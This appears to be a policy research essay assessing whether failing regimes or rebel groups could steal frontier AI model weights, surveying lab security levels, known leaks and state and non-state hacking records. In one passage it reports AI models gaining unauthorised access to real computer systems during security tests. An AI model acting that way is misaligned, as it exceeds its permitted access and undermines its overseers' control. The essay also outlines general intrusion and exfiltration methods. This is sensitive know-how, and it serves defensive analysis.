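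Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. In the 2025 editions, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with a mass-casualty attack, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. If Google did no more than its framework recommends, weights that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay at SL2. On RAND's scale, that would leave them exposed to a criminal syndicate, and so to any rebel movement that could hire one. Google may well do more, since it has defended its systems against state hackers for many years, but it has not promised more for that class of model.

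The European Union has gone furthest towards making such promises a public duty. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must set a "security goal" that states which attackers their defences are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside attackers other than states. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

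The Code's minimum covers rebels, criminals and disgruntled employees. It covers states only if they count as "other expected threat actors", and the developer decides whether a foreign intelligence service does. A company could therefore meet the minimum and still be vulnerable to the attackers RAND worries about most.

### What outsiders think

Thiergart gave the most specific outside estimate in her May 2025 talk. She thought most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4 and some at a much lower point. She presented this as her own estimate. She co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, so she has better information than most, but she was also urging policymakers to spend more on the problem.

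She said in the talk that some weights still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to stop this. That fits the lower end of her range. RAND's SL2 already requires a company to keep weights only on servers, so a lab that allowed this in 2025 had not fully met SL2.

If she was right, the typical frontier lab in 2025 was near SL3, the most important threshold here because at that level even a rich rebel movement would probably need an insider's help. The labs at "a much lower security point" may matter more than the typical lab, because a thief can pick the least protected company whose model is good enough. Her estimate is a year and a half old, though, and the better labs have probably improved since.

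Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, gave Congress a calmer picture in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he said that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices and that many of the important controls are familiar: layered defences, access controls, outside testing and continuous monitoring. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the forum's members and fund its work. Meserole did not rate their security or discuss the theft of weights.

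Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, describe some of the measures they want as significant departures from current practice. The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different thieves. Well-run ordinary security is most of what RAND asks for at SL2 and a large part of SL3, which covers criminals and, by inference, rebels. The unusual measures are meant to stop the strongest states. The draft's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Dane Stuckey, who runs security at OpenAI, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which suggests that they aren't close to it today.

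Thiergart and colleagues identify two weaknesses that are relevant well below the top security level. The first is in confidential computing, the hardware encryption that RAND asks for at SL4. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on the server's main processor, when the AI chip itself should control them. The second is that makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks. Encryption would therefore protect the weights less than it might seem to against someone who controls the data centre and not just a login.

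The second is vetting staff. A private company can interview people, check references and monitor what they do, but it can't run a government security clearance, and the task force doesn't know whether private vetting is enough. Thiergart said in her talk that government clearance is too slow for the industry, and that many of its technical staff are not American citizens, including some the companies couldn't replace. She wanted a new kind of vetting that would let companies keep those people.

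#### Who has checked?

RAND does not certify companies against its security levels, and nobody else is known to have published a graded assessment of a leading lab. Much of the public information comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports arguing that the danger from its models is acceptable. The first, released in February 2026, has a section on the security of model weights. The second came out in August and runs to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

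Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public versions of its reports and aims to have independent reviewers examine the reports. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request such a review. Independent review is better evidence than the company's word alone, but a reviewer who reads an argument about security learns less than a team that spends months trying to steal the weights. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would hire outside testers to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders. No frontier developer is known to have published the full results of such an exercise against its weights, which is reasonable because the results would help real thieves.

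AI companies' claims about specific security controls are easier to believe than their predictions about which attackers they could stop. Many employees would know whether a company requires two-person approval for access to weights, and a false statement about it could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected" is a prediction, like a claim that its defences would stop a criminal syndicate, and the public has no test result to compare it with.

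### Weights that have already leaked

The two leaks that RAND counted, Meta's and Mistral's, did not involve hacking. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and shared the weights with researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

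In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and one of those outsiders, or somebody close to them, passed them on. The cases therefore show little about whether a thief could break into a company that keeps its weights to itself. They do show the risk of having copies in many places, since weights can leak from a partner however well the company guards its own servers.

In October 2022 somebody broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a start-up that sells AI-generated stories and images, and the weights of its image generator soon circulated online. NovelAI was not a frontier developer, and its files were a few gigabytes, while a frontier model's are terabytes. Still, a hacker with no known state backing stole commercial weights from a company with ordinary security.

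No theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public since the Mistral leak, but there have been other security failures. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay on AI companies' defences, this happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected defenders. The month before, a badly configured website system had revealed the model's existence early, and Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

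None of these gave anyone else a copy of the weights. The group that reached Mythos could query it as a customer would, and Anthropic could shut off that access and, in principle, check its records to see what the group had asked. Someone with the weights has no such limits. For a losing side that needs one particular job done, a few days of unauthorised use might be nearly as good as stealing the weights, and the contractor route needed far less than 100 people and $10 million. Such access would not help a regime that wanted a permanent tool or something to sell.

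The Mythos case also somewhat weakens confidence in the companies' other defences. Companies usually guard weights more closely than customer access, because many people must use the model and very few need to copy it. But protecting either depends on companies and their partners controlling who has access.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The short list of known leaks is limited evidence that the defences work, because it partly reflects how leaks become known. The LLaMA, Mistral and NovelAI leaks came to light because someone put the files on the internet. A government that had stolen weights would have good reason to keep quiet, to protect its method and avoid retaliation.

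Companies can also miss failures in their own systems for a long time. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters guard against misuse and do not protect the weights, but nobody was trying to hide the gap, and a skilled thief would try to hide a theft.

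The summer's testing incidents also give some reason to doubt that a company would notice a theft at once. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside firm. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked whether it had failed to detect the breaches for months, and whether it had found them only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Test environments probably get less scrutiny than the servers that hold weights, so these failures are only a rough guide to how quickly a company would detect a theft.

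Even a company that knew its weights had been stolen might not tell the public. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Under the law as passed, the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the state keeps the reports confidential. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, even if no one was hurt. If Congress adopted the proposal, it would close the gap left by the injury requirement, which is larger than the one left by confidentiality.

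In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They asked whether each firm believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese theft, how many people had privileged access to them, and whether it had a policy of telling the government if someone linked to a foreign state copied them (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They requested answers by 26 May. The third question suggests that two senators who follow the subject did not know whether they would hear about a theft.

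A congressman's letter, unlike a subpoena, doesn't compel an answer, and a company can also reply without revealing much. When Anthropic replied in August to Rep. Casar's questions about its testing incidents, his office called the response insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted and, he wrote, had not fully answered most of his questions.

The lack of any publicly known theft of frontier weights is more reassuring about thieves whose thefts would probably become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance that a strong intelligence service had stolen frontier weights by now, and a 30 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public. Given that no theft is publicly known, the chance that one happened is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15 per cent, which is little changed. If the initial chance is also 20 per cent for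 a rebel movement or a collapsing regime, but a theft would have had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5 per cent.

The second figure for exposure should be higher than the first because a weak group would be clumsier, would probably need outside help to run the model, and might want to sell it or boast about it. Its members might also defect. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no losing side has stolen a frontier model so far, but poor evidence that no great power has. It is weaker evidence about whether a losing side could steal one, since none is publicly known to have tried.

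## What can a collapsing government's hackers and spies do?

Stealing weights from a company that has reached SL3 would probably take an OC4 operation, which RAND describes as about a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million. Most governments could find the money, but far fewer have a hundred people who could do the work, and a government close to collapse is usually losing such people.

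### What a hacking force needs

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but few run serious operations. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), security researcher Max Smeets explains why, dividing what a hacking force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. In a review of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*, Nakayama (2023) names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few states that actively use their cyber forces.

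A hacking force depends most on its people. It needs recruits who find software flaws, write tools and carry out the break-in. It also needs testers, system administrators, staff who register accounts and buy software, linguists, and analysts who understand the organisation under attack. Smeets also lists strategists and lawyers. A dictatorship could do without the lawyers but would need nearly everyone else. To steal weights, it would also need analysts who know how an AI company stores and runs its models, which few people outside the industry know.

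Some operations also need a spy on site. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on a Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic. The attackers used the intelligence he gathered about the machines to update and install the malware.

Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-day exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. He quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of America's National Security Agency, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without them. Victims often take weeks or months to install a fix, and in the meantime attackers can use publicly known flaws. That helps a poor regime, which needn't buy or discover rare flaws, but it helps less against an AI company that installs fixes within days. Persistence also takes time, which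 a failing regime may not have.

Malware is hard to test because attackers have to know how it will behave inside a network they have never seen. This can be harder than finding the flaw that lets it in, so large forces build practice networks, known as cyber ranges.

These ranges are part of what Smeets calls preparatory infrastructure, along with maps of other people's networks and databases of useful targets. Attackers keep this infrastructure from one operation to the next. Control infrastructure, such as the servers and web addresses that hackers use to run a break-in, is cheaper, and they usually abandon it after a failure. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to attack people involved in the 2016 American election. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, by contrast, maintains a database of computers used by network engineers around the world,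 because engineers have access to so much else. Between 2010 and 2011, its hackers worked through the network of the Belgian phone company Belgacom in stages until they reached its core. A theft of frontier weights would probably look more like the Belgacom operation than Fancy Bear's.

RAND also points out that a state that already has tools and infrastructure spends far less on each further attack than the full cost of developing one. A regime that has never built them has to spend the full amount of money and time on its first theft.

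### Where the rankings put them

Published rankings are a rough guide to which governments have such a force. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, sorted 15 states into three tiers in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021). It put Iran and North Korea in the lowest tier, which TRT World describes as states with some strengths and significant weaknesses. The report did not cover Syria, Myanmar or Venezuela, although it included several countries at an early stage of developing cyber capabilities, such as Indonesia.

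Harvard's Belfer Center compared 30 countries in its *National Cyber Power Index 2022*. Iran came 10th, up from 22nd two years earlier (Sivesind, 2022). North Korea came 14th overall but first for using hacking to make money, according to MeriTalk's *US Ranks Number 1 in New Cyber Power Report*. The index scores intent as well as capability and uses only public sources, so a country can climb just by hacking more openly.

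Neither ranking measures exactly what a weight thief needs. The IISS judges a country's whole cyber ecosystem in seven categories, which is why Japan shares a tier with North Korea, but a thief needs only the offensive part. The IISS also called North Korea's operations unsophisticated and short of skilled hackers. Experts told NK News that this underrated them, and North Korea's thefts since then suggest the experts were right. The IISS placed Iran in a low tier too, but credited it with "a relatively high level of operational maturity", The National reports.

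According to SecureWorld, the Belfer Center judged in its earlier index, from 2020, that only China, North Korea and Iran were building up their technology by illegal as well as legal means. Industrial spying by a well-run service doesn't always leave public traces, so the true list is probably longer. But it would be surprising if Syria or Venezuela belonged on it.

### Assad's Syria

The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Bashar al-Assad, appeared in 2011, the year the uprising against him began. Its main method was spear-phishing, sending a chosen person a convincing message to trick them into giving up a password. *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, a 2016 U.S. Department of Justice announcement, describes how the hackers used stolen passwords to deface websites, read email and take over social media accounts.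 In April 2013 one of them used a large news organisation's Twitter account to falsely announce that a bomb at the White House had injured the president. Later that year the group got into a Marine Corps recruiting website through an outside supplier and posted a message urging marines to refuse orders. From 2011 it also tried repeatedly to break into the computer systems of the U.S. president's office, but never succeeded.

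The group came closest to stealing from a leading technology company in January 2014, when hackers who claimed a link to it hijacked Microsoft's blogs, social media accounts and some internal email accounts, according to ITPro's *Microsoft confirms law enforcement docs stolen during recent hacks*. Microsoft concluded that they had apparently taken documents about law-enforcement inquiries. In March a news site reported a second breach, which Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny, according to eWeek. An attacker can read documents like these after tricking an employee into giving up an email password. Reaching source code, or anything else Microsoft guards closely, would have taken several more steps, and there is no public sign that the group took them.

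Some members also hacked for their own profit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two of them began breaking into online businesses in about 2013 and threatening to destroy or sell the data unless they were paid. One used the group's name to frighten a victim.

Over time the regime's hackers concentrated on Syrians. Meta's *Taking Action Against Hackers in Pakistan and Syria* (2021) reported that the company had removed from its platforms three groups linked to the Syrian government, which had targeted activists, journalists and people connected with the armed opposition. Meta connected the Syrian Electronic Army to Air Force Intelligence, one of Assad's main security agencies. Heimdal Security's *Pakistani and Syrian Threat Actors Banned from Facebook* describes the group's malware as partly commercial and partly customised. The group didn't need anything better, because an activist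 with an old phone is a much easier target than an AI company.

Files that journalists obtained after the Assad regime fell show what its spies did in its last years. *Damascus Dossier*, by the Syrian investigative reporting group SIRAJ, describes how the General Intelligence Directorate tracked 233 civilians under its last director, using devices that imitate mobile-phone masts and identify nearby phones. Seventeen of the cases concerned deals in foreign currency, and 178 fell under "various topics". Chinese instructors taught officers to use the devices, and Iranian instructors taught them to open locks on homes and offices. In October 2024, a few weeks before the regime fell, the spies approved an operation against SIRAJ's reporters, according to *Assad's war on journalists*. In November one branch offered to track 19 more people, and the security forces arrested four of them.

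The files cover only two agencies and might not record a secret foreign operation, but they show skilled officers targeting currency dealers and journalists as the state neared collapse.

The regime had already lost some of the people it would have needed for anything harder. Early in the uprising, a security branch ordered Waseem Hassan, a telecommunications engineer, to write an algorithm that would detect organised groups from their phone call patterns. Because buying the software abroad would take too long, the branch's commander gave him full authority to assemble a team of engineers and programmers, but he left the country instead.

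In the summer of 2024, Syrian army officers whose pay had fallen to about $20 a month began installing an app that promised them about $40 a month from a charity overseen by Assad's wife. The app asked for each officer's rank and exact posting, then installed spyware that sells for around $500, according to New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army*. The magazine estimates that the number of infected phones was probably in the thousands, but it could not establish who was behind the app. This doesn't prove that the intelligence services were as careless as the army, but they depended on the same impoverished state.

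### Iran

Iran is the harder case because its hackers are much better than Syria's and its government has also been under severe strain. Israel bombed the country for twelve days in June 2025. Mass protests broke out the following winter, and in 2026 Iran was in a wider conflict with Israel and the United States.

Iran's hacking force had years to grow before that. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American think tank, found that Iran's capabilities were home-grown and that its operations often led back to the Intelligence Ministry and the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force. The state's cyber budget rose twelvefold between 2013 and 2021, according to Iranian figures reported by the Israeli think tank INSS (2024).

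Many of Iran's best-known cyberattacks were destructive. In 2012 a group that most observers took for an Iranian front knocked more than 30,000 computers offline at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Second Tier Cyber Power*. In February 2014 hackers attacked the Sands casino company, whose chief executive was a fierce critic of Iran's nuclear programme, and a year later the American government publicly blamed Iran. Destroying data is easier than stealing it unnoticed, because the attacker doesn't have to keep the network working.

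Iran has also stolen on a large scale, if American prosecutors are right. In 2018 they charged nine Iranians with taking more than 30 terabytes of research and other data for the Revolutionary Guards over about four years, mostly from universities. That is several times the size of a frontier model's weights, so Iran's hackers can move large volumes of data. But they got in largely by tricking professors into giving up their passwords, and universities share much of their work anyway. In 2020 prosecutors accused three more Iranians of stealing from American aerospace and satellite companies. Prosecutors have also accused employees with links to Iran of taking company secrets, which requires no hackers.

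Unlike Syria, Iran therefore has a record of stealing guarded technology from foreign firms. But there is no public case of Iranian hackers stealing the most closely guarded property of a company as well defended as the leading AI developers.

The strain of the past two years has probably made such a theft less likely. At home, Iran uses its cyber capabilities to control society and keep the regime in power, according to *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Washington Institute argues that Iran put so much effort into domestic surveillance that it left itself unable to detect foreign attackers early. The results were visible in June 2025, when a group widely linked to Israel destroyed about $90 million held by Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *The Impact of the Iran Israel Cyberwar on Regional Security*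 (2026), from Rasanah, a Saudi institute that studies Iran, describes more than 15 years of cyber conflict between the two countries and Israel's clear advantage in capability.

An Iranian intelligence service that is hunting for Israeli agents in its own ranks has fewer people to spare for operations against AI labs in California. But war gives Iran a stronger reason to want the best hacking model available, and its operations abroad didn't stop. CSIS still calls Iran a capable foe.

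### Myanmar and Venezuela

There is much less public evidence about the other two regimes. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and has since lost large parts of the country to armed opponents. Before the coup, hundreds of soldiers ran fake Facebook pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. Afterwards, the army cut off the internet in areas of resistance and pressed phone companies to switch on interception equipment. Telenor, a Norwegian operator, cited that pressure as a reason for selling its Myanmar business.

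Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro also spied on its own citizens. The Spanish phone company Telefónica disclosed that in 2021 the authorities ordered it to monitor more than 1.5 million lines, about a fifth of its customers in the country. Monitoring at that scale requires legal power over a phone company, which doesn't help a government break into a foreign one.

Both countries have also been losing the young and educated people a hacking force would recruit from. Nearly eight million Venezuelans have emigrated since the mid-2010s. In 2024 Myanmar's army began conscripting young people, and many left the country to avoid serving.

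Neither regime is publicly known to have stolen guarded technology from a leading foreign firm. Attempts may have gone unreported, since security companies write most about the attackers their customers encounter. But none of the regimes' known cyber operations suggests that they could run an OC4 operation against an AI company.

### North Korea's thirty years

North Korea shows that a poor, isolated state can build a hacking force that steals from well-funded companies. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days. The hackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve large transfers. They then altered the software so that Bybit's managers saw a routine transfer on their screens while signing the money over to the thieves.

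The Bybit theft was in some ways good practice for stealing weights. The thieves had to study a particular company, find a weak supplier and chain several steps together without raising an alarm. But the money moved in a single transaction, so it didn't matter that Bybit noticed almost immediately. Stealing weights can take days, and a company that notices in time can cut the connection.

North Korea's record of stealing technology is less impressive. In 2024 American prosecutors said that its hackers had taken more than 30 gigabytes from a defence contractor, much of it dating from 2010 or earlier. A 2-terabyte weight file is more than sixty times larger. The country also places IT workers in foreign companies under false names, which may be the better route into an AI developer.

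North Korea took decades to become this capable. *The Great Cyber Game* says it started its hacking programme in the 1990s, but its attacks became common only in the late 2000s, when it began spying on South Korea. It attacked South Korean banks in 2013. In 2019 and 2020 it stole virtual currency worth $316.4 million, according to a UN figure cited by the German think tank DGAP. The Bybit theft came more than two decades after the programme began. One family has ruled throughout, so each generation of hackers could train the next.

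*North Korea's Evolving Cyber Strategies* describes cyber units that even now range from very low-skilled to high-skilled, so an operation to steal weights would have to compete with other work for the best units.

Hardship seems to have made North Korea's hackers more capable. *Mapping North Korean Cyber Strategies* (2022), from the Singapore research school RSIS, finds that the pandemic and tighter sanctions increased the pressure on them to raise money, and that their methods became relatively more sophisticated and creative. This suggests that a crisis doesn't always weaken a hacking force. But North Korea's crisis threatened the government's income, not its control, and its hackers could not simply leave, as Waseem Hassan did.

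### People, money, infrastructure and time

The grades below are inferences from these governments' records, and the two for Myanmar and Venezuela rest on thin evidence.

| Government | People | Money for OC4 | Infrastructure | Time | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2024 | Small groups with simple methods | Probably | Mostly for surveillance at home | Eleven days from the final offensive | OC2 to OC3 |
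| Iran, 2025–26 | Enough, but busy with war and unrest | Yes | Yes, built over more than a decade | Unclear | OC4 |
| Myanmar's junta | Few, and the young are leaving | Yes | Mostly for surveillance at home | Years of civil war so far | OC3 at most |
| Venezuela under Maduro | Few, after mass emigration | Yes | Mostly for surveillance at home | Years of decline, then one night | OC3 at most |
| North Korea | Enough | Yes | Yes, built over decades | No sign of collapse | OC4 |

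Money is the easiest requirement to meet. The money stolen from Bybit alone would pay for 150 operations at OC4's upper limit of $10 million. Even Assad's government, which paid its officers $20 a month, could probably have found $10 million, since senior commanders were making money by smuggling the drug captagon. But it could not have used that money to assemble a hundred trained people within a year.

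DGAP argues that training people and building know-how takes a long time, but that maintaining a force afterwards takes relatively little effort. A regime that built its force in good years might therefore keep it through bad ones, provided that its people stay. But engineers with skills that foreign employers want are among the first who can leave, and a government that fears its own citizens tends to assign those who remain to surveillance. By the time the regime is desperate enough to try stealing a model, it may still be good at tapping phones but have nobody left who can hack an AI company.

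Time is the hardest constraint. Suppose that a regime has the same chance of falling every month. If that chance is 5 per cent, the regime has about a 54 per cent chance of surviving the year that an OC4 operation takes (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). If it is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving the year drops to about 28 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, to about 7 per cent. A regime that survives the year still has to set the model up and get some use out of it. Real regimes don't face a constant risk, and calm periods can be misleading. In the summer of 2024 Assad controlled two-thirds of Syria, according to New Lines Magazine, and had little reason to think that he needed to attempt an operation so unlikely to succeed. By the time his government was falling, it was too late to start one. American forces seized Maduro in Caracas in a single night in January 2026, although his government stayed in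 office under his vice-president.

A regime with enough time to steal model weights may not feel desperate enough to accept the risk. The exception would be a regime that is declining slowly, knows it, and still has a competent intelligence service.

Some failing governments have kept capable spy services. East Germany sank into debt during the 1980s, but its security ministry, the Stasi, went on stealing microelectronics secrets from Western companies until the state collapsed. The Soviet KGB recruited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, in 1985, and when the Soviet Union broke up six years later, the KGB's Russian successor kept him on until his arrest in 1994. Both services had built their networks long before their states collapsed. East Germany's factories could never make advanced chips in the quantities it needed, which suggests that a stolen design may be worth little to a failing state.

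Iran comes closest to this pattern today. Its services have survived war and unrest and have stolen large volumes of data before, and a theft begun in a quieter period could continue through the next crisis. Such a theft might succeed against a company at SL3. Stealing from a company at SL4 would take an OC5 operation, which Iran has never shown it could run, even when its government was secure.

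## What have rebel movements achieved by hacking and espionage?

Rebel movements have far fewer resources than Iran, which built its hacking force over more than a decade with a state's budget, but several have run hacking operations for years. Most of their known operations targeted people close to the war they were fighting, and many began when someone installed a malicious app. Opponents of the Belarusian government have achieved considerably more, as has Lapsus$, a criminal gang that included teenagers and stole source code from Nvidia, Microsoft and Samsung.

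### Spying through phones

In the summer of 2018 Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, spied on Israeli soldiers through Golden Cup, a free app in Google's official store that showed live scores from the football World Cup. Handler (2022), in *The Cyber Strategy and Operations of Hamas*, explains that the app got past Google's checks because it fetched its spyware only after installation. Hamas could then track a phone's location, use its camera and microphone, and copy its files. In the few weeks before the army's security staff noticed, the app gathered non-public information about bases, offices and armoured vehicles.

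Hamas also used a running app to collect the phone numbers of soldiers who jogged in a sensitive area, then asked them to install a second app that contained spyware. It sent other soldiers fake dating apps. The Israeli army publicly blamed Hamas, and Handler agrees. He compares Hamas to a beginner hacker who lacks sophistication but is committed and learns quickly.

OilAlpha, a group that probably supports the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, worked in a similar way. In April and May 2022, while Saudi Arabia hosted talks between Yemeni leaders, the group sent malicious Android files over WhatsApp to politicians and journalists, according to CyberScoop's *Pro-Houthi hacking group linked to spyware operation on Arabian Peninsula*. Recorded Future (2023), an American security company, reported that the group impersonated aid organisations and used internet infrastructure reportedly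 under the direct control of the Houthi authorities. The Hacker News (2024) reports that in 2024 it targeted at least three aid organisations in Yemen, including CARE International and the Norwegian Refugee Council.

The Houthis may not have carried out even this modest campaign themselves. Recorded Future thought they had sponsored it but said it had insufficient evidence that Yemeni operatives were responsible, according to The Hacker News (2023). A year later, Recorded Future (2024) said little was known about how OilAlpha carried out its newer attacks.

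One volunteer carried out Islamic State's best-known hack. In June 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a young man from Kosovo, gained administrator access to a server that held an American company's website and the personal details of tens of thousands of its customers, according to the US Department of Justice. He picked out about 1,300 military and other personnel and passed the list to Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State. Hussain published it that August, boasting that the group was inside the Americans' email accounts and computer systems, though the list came from the company's customer database. An American court later sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison.

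Spying on phones can reveal a great deal about an army or a peace delegation. It would help much less in stealing model weights, because nobody keeps a 2-terabyte model on a phone. At best, the thief would get a password or a compromising photograph to use in the next step of the theft.

### Months inside neglected servers

Lebanese Cedar, a group with suspected ties to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, came closer to showing the patience that stealing weights would take. In January 2021 the Israeli security company ClearSky identified about 250 servers that the group had apparently breached in a campaign that began in early 2020. The victims included internet providers in the United States, Britain, Egypt, Israel and Saudi Arabia. ClearSky believed that the hackers had stolen from many more companies "over periods of months and years", as quoted in Security Affairs'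 *Lebanese Cedar APT group broke into telco and ISPs worldwide*.

The hackers used free tools to scan the internet for Oracle and Atlassian servers whose owners hadn't installed available fixes. The Hacker News (2021) lists three flaws they exploited, at least two of which had been public since 2019. They then installed Explosive, a remote-control program of their own that researchers first documented in 2015. So the group could write its own malware, maintain it for at least five years and stay hidden in foreign companies.

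But it could choose its victims. Someone who scans the internet for unpatched servers will always find some, while someone trying to steal model weights has only a handful of companies worth targeting and must get past whatever defences they have.

The link to Hezbollah is also uncertain. ClearSky used shared code to connect the 2020 attacks to the older ones, and attributed the group to "the Lebanese government or a political group in Lebanon", with several signs pointing to Hezbollah's cyber unit, according to The Jewish Press (2021). A state may therefore have carried out the longest-running covert theft attributed to a rebel movement.

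### The Cyber Partisans

The Cyber Partisans are anonymous Belarusians living abroad who want to bring down the dictatorship of Alexander Lukashenko. They aren't a rebel movement in the usual sense because they aren't armed. But they have no state of their own, and they have got further into government and company networks than any of the armed groups above.

In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a Belarusian opposition group, copied passport and police records from the Belarusian Interior Ministry and published some of them to embarrass officials. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the group said it had encrypted some of the state railway's servers. It demanded the release of 50 political prisoners and the removal of the Russian troops, and said it had spared the railway's safety systems. The railway's online services failed for a time, but it is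 unclear how much the attack delayed military trains.

In July 2025 the group joined Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian group, in an attack on Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, the two groups claimed to have spent a year working their way through the airline's network before destroying about 7,000 servers. They also claimed to have copied 12 terabytes of flight databases, 8 terabytes of company files and 2 terabytes of email.

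Russian prosecutors confirmed the attack, and Aeroflot cancelled more than 100 flights, according to *Pro-Ukraine hacktivists claim cyberattack on Russian Airline Aeroflot* (Paganini, 2025). The damage was probably smaller than the hackers said. They predicted that repairs might cost tens of millions of dollars, but Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, cites expert estimates that the disruption cost Aeroflot about $2.9 million. The airline said the day after the attack that it had restored its schedule.

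No outside investigator is known to have confirmed how much data the hackers copied. If their claim of 22 terabytes is right, they took eleven times as much data as a 2-terabyte model contains. Spread evenly over a year, that comes to about 5.6 megabits a second, which is below the 10-megabit limit in the earlier example of a company restricting outgoing traffic. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte file would take about 33 days. A limit that makes a theft take weeks therefore works only if someone notices the theft in that time, and the hackers say nobody at Aeroflot noticed them for a year.

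This is the best evidence that a non-state group could carry out the long, quiet part of a weight theft, but it has weaknesses besides the unverified numbers. According to Meduza, nobody has identified the people behind Silent Crow, so a Ukrainian state service may have helped. An airline's flight records and email are also easier to reach than a file that a company has deliberately isolated, because they are spread over many ordinary systems that thousands of employees use.

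### Close to home, and rarely for technology

Apart from Lebanese Cedar, these groups attacked enemies whose language they spoke or whose country they knew. That matters because social engineering depends on knowing what the victim will believe. Hamas knew what a bored Israeli conscript would download, but it would have to learn from scratch what might fool an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI.

These groups also had different aims from someone stealing model weights. They wanted to find people, frighten them, embarrass a government or stop its trains, and much of that is useful only if the victim finds out. No rebel movement is publicly known to have tried to steal guarded technology from a leading foreign company, so the record is better evidence of what these groups wanted than of the most they could do. It is also incomplete, since we know about Lebanese Cedar's thefts only because a security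 company went looking.

Hackers linked to Hamas seemed to stop work entirely after its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Hamas Cyberattacks Ceased After the Oct. 7 Terror Attack. But Why?* (2024). Experts were unsure why, but one likely reason is that Israel cut Gaza's electricity and communications and bombed the territory for months, which would stop most hackers based there. The Cyber Partisans could keep working because they live abroad. A losing movement's best hackers are therefore likely to be in its diaspora, where its command may have little control over them.

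### The teenagers who robbed Nvidia

The hacking gang Lapsus$ is the obvious objection to this. It had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were minors, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, an American government panel that investigated major hacks, found no evidence that a state was behind the gang.

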